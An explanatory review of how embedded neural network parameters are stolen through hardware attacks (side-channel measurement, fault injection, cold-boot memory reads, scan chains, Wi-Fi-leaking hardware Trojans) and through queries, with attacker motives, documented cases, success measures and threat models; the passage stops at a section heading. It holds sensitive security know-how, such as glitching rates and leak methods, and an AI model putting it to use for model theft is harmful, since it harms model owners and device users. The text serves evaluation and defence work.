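# Theft of neural network parameters through hardware attacks: copying a model and preparing later attacks

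## What an embedded model's parameters are and how hardware exposes them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Many networks now run inside the product that uses them, such as a camera, an industrial sensor, a car or a phone, and these are called embedded models. Every customer therefore receives the parameters, sealed inside the device. Parameter theft through hardware means extracting them by measuring the chip, disturbing it, reading its memory or tampering with its design.

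A thief may want a working copy of the model without supplying the data, computing time and expertise needed to train it. The stolen parameters also help to prepare later attacks on the same model. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a move from a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, towards a white-box one, where they know the internals. The attacker can then calculate which small change to an input will produce a wrong answer, instead of finding it by trial and error.

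In the 1990s cryptographers showed that they could recover a chip's secret keys by timing its operations or recording its power draw, even when the cipher was mathematically sound. Researchers began applying these methods to neural networks in 2018, according to Méndez Real and Salvador's *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021). The best-known early result is CSI NN, an electromagnetic attack on small networks, which Picek and his co-authors presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019.

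### From one neuron to a million parameters

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a short piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple "activation" function:

output = activation(sum of weight × input, plus bias)

For a neuron with inputs 2, 5 and 1, weights 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5, and a bias of 0.3, the chip first computes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 and stores it. It then adds 5 × −0.4 = −2.0, which brings the running sum to −1.0, and 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, which brings it to 0.5. Adding the bias gives 0.8. ReLU (rectified linear unit), a widely used activation function, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so this neuron's output is 0.8. If the third input were 0 instead of 1, the total would be −0.7 and the output would be 0.

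The first intermediate total, 1.0, depends only on the first weight, and the second, −1.0, depends on the first two. An attacker who knows the inputs and can learn a little about each total can therefore work out the weights one at a time.

A layer is a set of neurons whose outputs become the inputs of the next layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every input. A convolutional layer, common in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights across the image, so it uses the same few weights many times.

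Even a network that is small by current standards can have more than a million parameters. *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a paper about a network that sorts small colour pictures from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. It has 3,072 inputs and 8 hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. Each neuron in the first hidden layer has 3,072 weights and a bias, so that layer has 786,688 parameters. The other seven hidden layers have 65,792 each, and an output layer of ten neurons has 2,570, for a total of 1,249,802.

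A model's architecture is the number, type, size and order of its layers, without the parameter values. A thief generally needs to know the architecture before he can make sense of any parameters. In *SoK*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) surveyed the published physical side-channel attacks on neural networks. Every attack they covered that recovered parameters either assumed the architecture was known or extracted it first.

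Training normally happens on a much larger machine, and the device only performs inference, which means applying the finished parameters to new inputs. The parameters therefore stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker can measure them as often as he can make the device run. They may differ slightly from the trained values, because engineers often quantise a network for a small device, for instance by rounding 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers. Going from 32 to 8 bits per parameter shrinks the CIFAR10 network from 5 megabytes to about 1.25. An attacker who steals the parameters from the device gets the rounded network, which doesn't give exactly the same outputs as the original.

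### The path through the device

The parameters are stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. When the model loads, the processor usually copies them into working memory. On a small microcontroller, this memory is on the chip itself, or the processor may skip the copy and read weights directly from flash. A larger network does not fit on the chip, so the device holds it in a separate memory chip (DRAM). A bus, a set of wires between the chips, carries the weights across as the calculation needs them. Inside the processor, or inside an accelerator (a circuit built for neural-network arithmetic), the weights pass through small buffers into registers, the storage cells next to the arithmetic units that perform the multiplication.

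The obvious protection is to encrypt the model file in flash. This stops a thief who removes the flash chip and reads it, unless he also gets the key. It does not protect the weights after decryption, and the device has to decrypt them before it can compute because an ordinary multiplier needs their actual values. Designers can move decryption closer to where the weights are used. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, describes accelerators that encrypt all data they send to external memory and keep the key on the chip.

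| Where the parameters are | Only flash encrypted | Flash and external memory encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| External working memory and bus | In the clear | Encrypted, but addresses and timing stay visible |
| On-chip buffers | In the clear | In the clear |
| Registers and arithmetic units | In the clear | In the clear |

The visible addresses can reveal a model's layer structure even when the data is encrypted. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack on an accelerator whose external memory was fully encrypted. The attackers watched only which addresses the chip wrote and read. One layer writes its outputs and the next layer reads them back, so a write followed by a read at the same address marks the boundary between layers. The size of each block of addresses narrows down the layer's dimensions.

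The same attack then targeted the weights by exploiting a hardware optimization. Some accelerators save time by not storing outputs that ReLU has turned to zero, so an attacker can tell from the memory traffic whether a neuron's total was positive. If the attacker holds the first and third inputs of the earlier example neuron at 0 and raises the second, the output disappears once that input reaches 0.75. This value is the bias divided by the size of the weight, 0.3 / 0.4, so the attacker learns the ratio of the two parameters without decrypting anything.

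Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, would in principle cover the last two rows of the table, but Méndez Real and Salvador judged that it required too much computation for the systems of 2021. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with full administrative control of the main processor can potentially read any data that processor handles, and then doesn't need to attack the accelerator.

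### The families of hardware attack

Side-channel attacks measure a chip without interfering with its operation. Transistors draw current when they switch, and how many switch depends on the data, so the chip's power draw and electromagnetic field vary with the numbers it is processing. Running time can vary too. A single recording of these signals, called a trace, may be enough to show where one layer ends and the next begins. Recovering parameters generally takes statistics over many traces. In correlation power analysis, for example, the attacker tries different values for a weight and checks which one best predicts the variation between traces. Most of these attacks require a probe close to the chip, although Lee and colleagues cite some that worked remotely, through power-monitoring software or a circuit that shared a reprogrammable chip with the victim model.

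Neural-network accelerators are harder to attack with these methods than cryptographic chips. According to Lee and colleagues, many arithmetic units run at once and their signals mix, while dedicated circuits finish in a fixed number of cycles, so timing reveals little more than the length of a layer. Networks also aren't standardised the way ciphers are. The secret is much larger too: the CIFAR10 network at 8 bits per parameter has about 10 million bits, against 128 or 256 for a typical key. However, the thief can tolerate some mistakes, because a network usually still works with small random errors in its weights, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless.

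In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage or the clock, or aims a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at the chip, so that a calculation goes wrong or a stored bit flips. Rowhammer does this through software alone, by repeatedly accessing rows of DRAM until bits in a neighbouring row change. Most research on faults in neural networks concerns corrupting the model's answers, but faults can also expose parameters. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the architecture and compares the result of a normal run with the result of a run on faulty data. Suppose a fault changed the second input of the example neuron from 5 to 0, and the total rose from 0.8 to 2.8. Dividing the difference of 2.0 by 5 gives the size of the weight, 0.4, and the weight must be negative because removing the input raised the total. An attacker on a real device often sees only the network's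 final outputs, which makes the weights much harder to work out. Fault injection also tends to leave detectable traces, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, while passive listening is hard to notice.

An attacker can also read the stored bits directly instead of inferring them. Lee and colleagues report a "cold-boot" attack on a commercially available edge accelerator. DRAM keeps its contents for a while after losing power, and for longer when cold, so the attackers chilled the memory, forced an abnormal restart and read what remained. They had to know the device's model storage format, which is public where the maker relies on open-source software, and repair the bits that had decayed. An attacker who can probe the memory bus can similarly read the data crossing it, but the bus is harder to reach when memory and processor share one package. Reading on-chip memory is harder still and can require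 opening the package and placing microscopic probes on the metal lines inside.

Test ports can also expose parameters. Many chips have a scan chain, a path that lets manufacturers shift out the chip's internal state to check for defects. Potluri and Aysu reported in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* that coarse access to the outputs of the non-linear layers (ReLU and its variants) is enough to steal a model. Simple algebra can recover parameters from such outputs. The example neuron has four unknowns (three weights and a bias), so four runs with suitably different known inputs, each leaving the total positive, give four linear equations that determine all four values.

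Finally, an attacker can add a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, while the chip is being designed or manufactured. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) built one that copies weights from memory and hides them in the device's ordinary Wi-Fi traffic. It encodes one byte of weights in each transmission frame by slightly changing the frame's opening signal, and a receiver within Wi-Fi range (which they estimate at 30 to 50 metres indoors) collects the bytes. Leaking the CIFAR10 network at 8 bits per weight would take about 1.25 million frames. The Trojan added roughly 1 per cent to the logic of the transmitter design, and they report that it leaks the largest of their four test models within two hours over a stable, fast connection.

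This attacker does not need to touch the device, but needs the cooperation of the company that designed or fabricated it and must already know the model's architecture. The accelerator did not fit on the prototype board, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They therefore assumed, but did not show, that the Trojan could tap a working accelerator's memory. Other Trojans serve different purposes. *FINN-Tro* (2026) inserted one while a design tool was automatically generating an accelerator. The Trojan passed the tool's checks and lowered the model's accuracy on a real board, but it did not leak any parameters.

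### What queries alone can reach

Query-based extraction needs none of this access. The attacker sends inputs, collects the outputs, and either trains a new network on them or tries to solve for the original parameters. Joud and colleagues explain that, to solve for the parameters of a ReLU network, the attacker crafts inputs that bring exactly one neuron to the point where its weighted sum changes sign, then uses the change in the output at that point to identify the weights attached to that neuron.

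For the CIFAR10 network, one such attack, described in the paper that Schneier quoted, replaced an exhaustive search over 2^256 possibilities, which no computer could finish, with techniques that took 30 minutes on a 256-core machine. Secure hardware therefore does not guarantee that the parameters are safe. But every output depends on a great many of the network's 1.2 million parameters, and the attacker has to separate their effects using only inputs and outputs. A physical measurement, by contrast, can capture a single neuron's running sum while it depends on only one or two unknown weights.

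The usual defences also differ. An online service can limit the number of queries or round the confidence scores it returns. Once an attacker has the device, the owner may have no server to count queries, and rounding the final output does not change the chip's power draw during earlier layers. Horváth and colleagues therefore warn that guarantees against software attacks may not hold against physical ones. An attacker can also combine both kinds of attack. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses side channels to aid query-based extraction when the model returns only a label, without confidence scores.

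## Identify who would want the parameters, and why

Papers on hardware theft usually describe a hypothetical thief and motive. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) describe an electromagnetic attack on graphics processors by someone who can't or won't pay for training, which can cost tens of millions of dollars, or who lacks the private data behind the model. Barbaza and colleagues suggest that their Wi-Fi attacker would want the weights because they are valuable property and because they help in crafting inputs that fool the model. These motives are plausible, but recorded cases are better evidence of who takes models and how. Most of the cases below involve software. The people who attacked real products through hardware were researchers and tinkerers with their own aims.

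### Competitors, counterfeiters and chip makers

A competitor wants a model that performs as well as the original. It doesn't need the same parameters and would rather not copy the original's mistakes. Joud and colleagues distinguish stealing a model's performance from recovering the model exactly, and note that research on model extraction has largely neglected performance theft. A competitor can often settle for copying the model's behaviour, which doesn't require a hardware attack.

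Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) gives a commercial example. It reports frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy Gemini, Google's large language model, through ordinary access. The attempts used distillation, which means training a "student" model on another model's answers. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before showing it to users. Google's analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They report that Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

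Google (2026), in a post announcing the report, called such attempts a type of corporate espionage. Google is the only source for this account and named no culprit. The attackers took no parameters and could not have bought a device containing them, because Gemini runs on Google's servers. The case is good evidence that companies will copy a rival's model when an ordinary account is enough, but weak evidence that they would set up a laboratory to do it. A competitor could rationally spend up to the cost of developing its own model, minus the expected loss from being caught selling a copy.

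A maker of counterfeit devices only needs the replica to work. If the counterfeiter can buy the same chip and copy the contents of its storage, the encrypted model may run on the replica without anyone learning the weights. The counterfeiter needs the parameters when the decryption key is tied to one individual chip, or when the replica will use a cheaper chip of another type. This motive is an inference from the economics of counterfeiting, with no recorded case to support it.

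The attacker described by Barbaza and colleagues needs help from the chip's designer or manufacturer, and that company may itself be the thief. It already has the access that other thieves must obtain, but it risks losing its customers if one of them finds the malicious circuit. This actor is also an assumption of the threat model.

### Customers who avoid a licence

Many app developers license a finished model from a specialist supplier. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone itself. Many used software from suppliers such as SenseTime and Face++, which sell ready-made face recognition and similar functions. Under an "offline" licence, the app never contacts the supplier, so the supplier cannot count the devices that use the model and has trouble noticing an unpaid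 copy. Such a licence cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year at the Face++ prices the researchers cite.

They found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and concluded that illegal use was likely. They inferred this from matching files, and a common parent company or a reseller's agreement could explain some of the matches. Even so, this is the closest thing to direct evidence of customers taking models without paying.

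These customers had little reason to extract parameters. Developers typically shipped the licence file unprotected in the same package as the encrypted model, and the supplier's software decrypted the model once it had checked the licence. Somebody who copies the model, the software and the licence file gets a working product without having to decrypt the weights themselves. An "online" licence is harder to abuse because each device has to register with the supplier, but the obvious way around this is to attack the registration check in software.

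Car owners have a similar motive. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes a hardware attack on Tesla's infotainment computer. It lists curiosity, replacing the car's software and activating features that Tesla had locked among the reasons to "jailbreak" a car (remove the maker's restrictions). Tesla also sells its "full self-driving" functions as an in-car purchase. An owner who wanted them for free would need to switch them on, but wouldn't need to copy the weights. A customer trying to avoid a fee won't rationally spend more than that fee on an attack, which rules out most laboratory work for a single car but not for a licence that costs six figures a year.

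### Criminals who want to defeat a check

A fraudster who wants to pass a face check needs to know where the model goes wrong. The stolen copy therefore has to make the same mistakes as the original rather than be more accurate.

Embedded models are natural targets because app makers use them for security. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection, which checks that a live person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, in 872 of the 1,468 apps with embedded models. They found no comparable security use among the 1,341 apps that sent data to a model on a server. More than 100 of the apps with embedded models offered banking or loans. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, so a thief who copied it from one app could prepare attacks on all 81.

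According to Sun and colleagues, criminals could use leaked models to impersonate loan applicants and borrow in their names. They infer this from how the apps work and report no case of it. A fraudster could also install the app on his own phone and try masks or altered videos until one passed, and would want the parameters only if that failed or took too many attempts. Malware writers are in the same position. One app in the study contained a malware detector whose developer had left the model readable but encrypted the list of program features it took as input. The researchers recovered the list too, and an attacker who did the same could check a new program against the detector before releasing it.

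*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is the best demonstration on a physical product. The lab had used software vulnerabilities to gain root access (full administrative control) to the driver-assistance computer of a Tesla Model S. The firmware was not encrypted, so the researchers could study how its networks detected rain and lane markings. They then made adversarial inputs, which are altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. One set triggered the wipers, and small changes to the road surface caused the car to steer into the oncoming lane.

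Neither of these attacks required access to the target car's computer. The researchers needed control of a similar car only while they prepared. A criminal would follow the same pattern, but Tencent Keen Security Lab's motive was research, and it had reported its earlier remote break-in to Tesla, which fixed the problem. The case therefore documents the technique, but the criminal motive is still an assumption.

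### State services

Google's analysts observed no direct attacks on frontier models, the most capable models available, by the government-backed hacking groups they tracked in 2025. Groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia did use Gemini for tasks such as researching targets and writing phishing messages. The absence of observed attacks covers only groups Google tracks and attacks it noticed. It also concerns models on servers, so it has little bearing on models in a camera or drone that a state service can seize and take apart.

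A state service could use the parameters of a rival's embedded detector to help find what the detector overlooks. It could pay specialists for months of work, might capture devices that are not for sale, and could put pressure on a chip manufacturer in its own country. All of this is inference, but it matters to an evaluator because defences that make theft more expensive than the model is worth may not deter an attacker who isn't concerned about expense. The evaluator should assume that an attacker has a well-equipped laboratory if the target is a vehicle or a border camera, but that assumption would be hard to justify for a toy.

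### Researchers, auditors and owners

Researchers' motives are the easiest to document because they publish them, and researchers also carried out the hardware attacks on real products. At the end of 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hacker association. The abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), gives as their reason that Tesla's security, which protects its code and models from competitors, also keeps crash investigators from camera recordings and sensor data. The researchers gained root access by voltage glitching, which injects a fault by briefly lowering the supply voltage.

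In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. The car downloads encrypted weights, a dedicated processor decrypts the key, and the decrypted weights never leave the protected memory of the neural-network accelerator. But the chain of trust begins with a check at startup that the computer's software carries Tesla's signature. The researchers replaced Tesla's root certificate, which the computer uses to check signatures, with their own and used the voltage drop to make the computer accept it.

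The researchers succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, all on one chip. That is about one success in 206 tries, or roughly one every six seconds at 33 tries per second. They list the weight encryption key among the things an attacker can then extract, though two deeper keys of the chip appeared to be safe. They warn that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights", but they do not report decrypting the model and running a copy elsewhere. They themselves wanted access in order to let outsiders examine the system for privacy violations, support forensic work and look for vulnerabilities, including to adversarial inputs.

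An owner's interest in their own device can have the same result. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze says a friend approached her in 2024 because Magic Leap had shut down the activation servers for its headsets, which left working hardware useless. She used fault injection to copy the startup code built into the headset's Nvidia chip. She found a flaw in the code that an attacker can exploit over USB and that Nvidia cannot patch in existing chips. The flaw affects every chip of that type, including those Tesla used in two earlier versions of Autopilot.

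Katze's case changes the usual estimate of what a hardware attack requires. The difficult part was finding the flaw, and she had to do that only once. Anyone who uses the flaw afterwards needs only a cable and her findings. Kühnapfel and colleagues likewise offer a jailbreak for Autopilot. A thief with a small budget may therefore be able to use work that an honest researcher did for other reasons, so an evaluator should check what has already been published about the chip before estimating the skill an attacker needs.

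No thief in these cases used a hardware attack to steal a working model. The Autopilot research comes closest, since it reaches the key that protects the weights of a product on the market. All the hardware attacks on real products described here targeted the startup process. None of them recovered weights by measuring power draw or electromagnetic emissions, the method that most academic papers on physical extraction examine.

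### The cheaper routes

A rational thief tries the easiest route first and moves to another if a defence blocks it. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a medical app that diagnoses illnesses on a phone. The attacker downloads the app and unpacks it, but the developer has encrypted the model. She runs the app on her own phone and searches the memory for the decrypted model, but it runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software cannot read. She then monitors the data passing between it and the rest of the phone, but the developer has shuffled the data to make it uninformative. Finally, she queries the model and trains a copy on its answers, so the developer makes the answers misleading. This order is only an example, and a thief who only wants a model that behaves similarly may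 start with queries.

Many thieves would not need a hardware attack to copy a model from a phone app. Of the 1,468 apps that Sun and colleagues examined, 602 (41 per cent) stored their models without encryption, so downloading and unpacking the app was enough. To test whether encryption protected the rest, the researchers chose 82 apps and got the model to run in 29 of them. In 18 of those 29 (62 per cent, although the paper gives 66), they copied the decrypted model from memory with widely available tools. Many of the apps whose models they could not run required a local phone number or bank account first, which would be a smaller obstacle to a local criminal. Because developers reuse models, these 18 copies affected 347 apps.

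The researchers contacted 12 major vendors about the leaks and heard back from five. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could encrypt them securely. These 2020 results show what a thief could do without using a probe, though developers may protect their models better now.

Nayan and colleagues also checked how many of the published attacks they could reproduce. Of four attacks on app files, three came with public code, and all three worked. Of 14 attacks on the signals and data traffic inside a device, a group that includes the side-channel attacks, three came with public code, and two of those worked. An attack without public code may still work, but a thief without specialist staff would have to rebuild it from the paper.

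In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rated the attacks on very small devices using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry severity scale that runs to 10. Reading the memory through an open port scored 4.6 and a side-channel attack 4.2. The two ratings differ only in complexity, which is low for the port and high for the side channel. Eavesdropping on the device's network traffic scored higher, at 6.5, because the attacker only has to be nearby. A thief can collect a model this way during an update if the manufacturer sends it unencrypted. The scores are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often anyone tries these attacks.

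An employee with access to the developer's files can bypass the device and take the original model at full precision, with its architecture and perhaps its training data, instead of the rounded version on the device. An intruder in the company's network can do the same, and Google's analysts describe such intrusions as the traditional way to steal advanced technology. The employee takes a serious legal risk, but protections inside the chip can't prevent either kind of theft.

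| Route | What the thief needs | What the thief gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| App package or firmware | A copy of the file | The exact deployed model | Encrypted storage |
| Memory of the running device | Software control of the device | The exact deployed model | Memory that other software cannot read |
| Queries | Many inputs and their outputs | Usually an approximate copy | Query limits, uninformative outputs |
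| Insider or network intrusion | Access to the developer's files | The original model | The developer's own security |
| Hardware attack | The device, equipment and skill | Anything from a few weights to the decryption key | Physical protections in the chip |

### When hardware is the rational choice

A hardware attack makes sense when the manufacturer has blocked easier methods and the model is still worth the effort. Keen Lab could read the firmware of the 2017 version of Tesla's Autopilot as soon as it had software access. Tesla later encrypted the storage and then kept the decrypted weights in protected memory, so the Berlin researchers turned to fault injection.

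Query limits can also push a thief towards physical measurement, which *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, points out avoids them. An embedded model may have no such limits but still reveal very little with each query. For example, the wiper network outputs the probability that the windscreen is wet, but a person outside the car sees only whether the wipers move.

The thief also needs devices to work on. If the product is cheap and widely sold, he can buy ten and ruin nine while learning how to extract the model. He has to succeed only once, because every unit normally carries the same weights. This advantage shrinks if the manufacturer replaces the model every few weeks. A criminal preparing adversarial inputs would then have to keep up with each version, though a competitor might be content with an old one.

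A thief who chooses a hardware attack should prefer the decryption key to the weights. The key is far smaller than the parameters of even a small network, and it lets him decrypt every weight without error, however large the model is. Measuring the weights one by one makes sense only if he cannot get the key, or if the chip stores the weights unencrypted behind a lock he cannot open.

An industrial vibration sensor that warns of a failing bearing could be such a case. Suppose the manufacturer trained its model on years of recordings from broken machines, which a competitor doesn't have. The sensor costs little, never connects to a network and shows only a green or red light. Its microcontroller blocks reads of its memory. Each query gives the competitor a single bit of information, there is no app to unpack, and bribing an employee is a crime that someone may report. Side-channel measurement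 is then a serious option if the model is worth more than the laboratory time costs. But if the manufacturer forgot to lock the memory, the competitor can read the weights through the debugging port and doesn't need a laboratory.

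## State what counts as theft and what the attacker is assumed to have

The competitor from the previous section only needs a copy that performs as well as the original, while the fraudster needs one that makes the same mistakes. Researchers measure success in both ways and in several others, so an evaluator who reads that an attack achieved 99 per cent has to find out what the researchers measured and what they assumed the attacker had. Some attacks begin with information or access that a real thief would struggle to get.

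### Measures of success

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked a model thief's possible goals by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, the probability (Pr) that the copy gives the correct answer for an input x:

task accuracy = Pr[copy(x) = correct answer for x]

Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong:

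fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = victim(x)]

Researchers estimate accuracy and fidelity on a set of test inputs by counting how often the copy is correct and how often it gives the same answer as the victim. Suppose the victim and the copy are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 inputs, they agree on all 1,000. If they never fail on the same input, they disagree on 200 and agree on 800. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate can therefore have a fidelity anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent.

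If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 810 inputs and both wrong on about 10, so they would agree on 810 to 820. A competitor who trained his own model to the same accuracy without copying would probably reach at least that level of agreement, because both models tend to get the same difficult inputs wrong. A fidelity of 82 per cent is therefore not evidence of theft in this case.

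Fidelity limits accuracy more tightly. If the victim is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and the copy agrees with it on 950, the copy is right on 850 to 950, because the two can differ in score by at most the 50 inputs on which they disagree. A copy with high fidelity can still be useless. If the vibration sensor shows green for 990 of 1,000 readings, a copy that always shows green has a fidelity of 99 per cent but never reports a failing bearing. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate fidelity figures for the rare answers.

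The choice of test inputs matters too. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker preparing adversarial inputs cares about whether the copy agrees with the victim on altered inputs, and a copy can match the victim on every ordinary photograph and still differ on altered ones.

Functional equivalence is a stricter goal, because the two models must give the same output for every possible input:

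copy(x) = victim(x) for all x

"Output" here means all the scores that the model calculates, not only the winning label. Two models with the same outputs may still have different parameters. The example neuron from the first section has weights 0.5, −0.4 and 1.5 and a bias of 0.3, and outputs 0.8 for the inputs 2, 5 and 1. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by 0.6, it adds 0.48 to its sum. Doubling the first neuron's weights and bias to 1.0, −0.8, 3.0 and 0.6 doubles its total to 2.0 − 4.0 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. Halving the outgoing weight to 0.3 then brings the contribution back to 0.48, with no change to the next neuron's bias.

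If the third input is 0, the total is −0.7 in the original and −1.4 in the altered version, and ReLU turns both into zero. The same rescaling works for any positive factor and any ReLU neuron. Reordering the neurons in a layer, or adding a neuron that never contributes anything, also leaves the outputs unchanged. The outputs therefore can't show which version the owner trained, so queries alone can never establish the exact original parameters of a ReLU network, as Jagielski and colleagues conclude, but a thief doesn't need them for most purposes.

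Researchers sometimes use the term "functionally equivalent" too loosely. Jagielski and colleagues list CSI NN, an early electromagnetic attack, as functionally equivalent extraction. But in *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note that CSI NN did not extract the biases. Without its bias, the example neuron would output 0.5 instead of 0.8.

Testing can disprove functional equivalence but rarely prove it. Jagielski and colleagues show that comparing two networks is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. They also construct networks that return zero except in one tiny region of the input space. With 8-bit pixels and a layer of only 12 neurons, an attacker may need on the order of 256^4 queries, or about 4 billion, to find that region. Such networks are contrived, and the limit applies only to an attacker who sees nothing but inputs and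 outputs, so someone who measures the chip can avoid it.

Calculations on real machines also involve rounding, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, defined a relaxed version. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

Pr[|copy(x) − victim(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

ε (epsilon) is the largest difference in output that still counts as a match, and δ (delta) is the share of inputs on which the difference may be larger. One attack extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits, using roughly 3 million queries and less than an hour. For all but one in a billion inputs, the copy's output was within about 0.00000001 of the victim's, and the worst-case difference was about 0.00000004.

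The worst-case figure (δ = 0) is more informative because Carlini and colleagues counted over all possible 784-pixel images, nearly all of which look like random static. Real digits are such a small share of these images that even a tiny δ could in principle exclude every real digit. A small ε also doesn't guarantee that the victim and the copy give identical answers. If a device unlocks at a score of 0.5, a victim score of 0.502 and a copy score of 0.498 lead to opposite decisions, although they differ by only 0.004.

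Bit-exact recovery means that every stored parameter bit in the copy matches the corresponding bit in the victim. Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction as an unattainable ideal because they consider only attackers who query the model, but a thief who reads the device's memory or obtains the decryption key can achieve it.

| Aim | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| Sell a competing product | Task accuracy |
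| Prepare adversarial inputs | Fidelity on slightly altered inputs |
| Find out whether a person's record was in the training data | Agreement of the confidence scores, including on unusual records |
| Study what the model has learned internally | Functional equivalence |
| Change chosen bits in the running device | Bit-exact recovery of those bits, and their location in memory |

The last aim does not require the whole model. A few hundred correctly recovered bits may be enough for tampering, even if they are useless as a copy.

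### What a threat model has to state

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as inputs and receives the raw output. They also assume that the network has a single output, calculates in 64-bit precision and uses only ReLU. They consider only the ReLU assumption fundamental to the method. A hardware attack may not need several of these conditions, but it requires others, including access to the device.

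A threat model should give the attacker's distance and the duration of the attack, because physical access can mean very different things. Kurian and colleagues used a probe at the chip and needed about three hours for each layer of the network. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up a graphics processor's emissions with an antenna several metres away, and an average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. In the Wi-Fi attack of Barbaza and colleagues, the thief never handles the victim's device, but someone must alter the chip before it is sold. Duration hardly limits a thief who can buy the product, though it matters when the target is a border camera or a machine in somebody else's factory.

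Many attacks also rely on an open device, which is a unit of the same type that the attacker fully controls and uses to learn how the target leaks. Buying a second unit isn't enough if the manufacturer has locked it, because the attacker has to load his own models and compare their signals with the target's. If the chip's maker sells a development board, he may be able to use that instead. The threat model should then include whether anyone has shown that signals measured on the board match those of the product.

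An attacker may choose the model's inputs, only know them, or not know them at all. To recover weights from power or electromagnetic traces, he normally needs to know the inputs, because he has to predict the intermediate totals. Carlini and colleagues assume much finer control, since their attacker searches for the precise input at which a neuron switches on. An attacker holding pictures up to a camera can't do that, because the lens, the lighting and the rounding to 256 brightness levels all change the input. An attacker who can feed data directly to the processor has far better control.

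What the attacker sees of the outputs can change the cost enormously. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents an attack for a model that returns only a label. The number of queries grows roughly as

d × 2^n × log2(1/ε)

where d is the number of inputs to the network, n the number of neurons and ε the chosen precision. Every additional neuron doubles the work. For 20 neurons the middle factor is about a million, and for 40 it is about a trillion. The paper also adds a positive constant c to the definition of functional equivalence, since a label that depends only on whether a score is above zero stays the same when every score is multiplied by c.

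Access to training data matters most to an attacker who trains a copy on the victim model's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues used part of a public set of 1.3 million images, without its labels, to copy a model that its owner had trained on a billion private images. Suitable data is harder to find for some other tasks, such as those that need recordings of failing bearings. An attacker who recovers every parameter exactly needs no training data, but may need some to repair a partial copy.

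| Attack | Access | Architecture | Inputs | Outputs seen | Data | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, by training a copy | Queries only | The thief can choose his own | Public images | Class probabilities | Unlabelled images | An approximate copy |
| Carlini and colleagues | Queries only | Known | Freely chosen | Raw output | None | All parameters, up to order and scale |
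| Kurian and colleagues | Probe at the chip; attacker runs his own models on the device | Unknown | Random, of the right size | None | None | Architecture |
| Xiao and colleagues | Antenna within about 6 metres; similar graphics processor for preparation | Unknown, but built from familiar layer types | No control needed | None | None | Architecture, with errors |
| Barbaza and colleagues | Altered chip, then Wi-Fi range | Known | No control needed | None | None | Parameters, with possible bit errors |

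None of the three hardware attacks in the table needs the model's outputs, but none gives a complete copy to an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the model. Only one recovers parameters, and it requires the attacker to know the architecture already, which the other two do not.

### How safe it is to assume a known architecture

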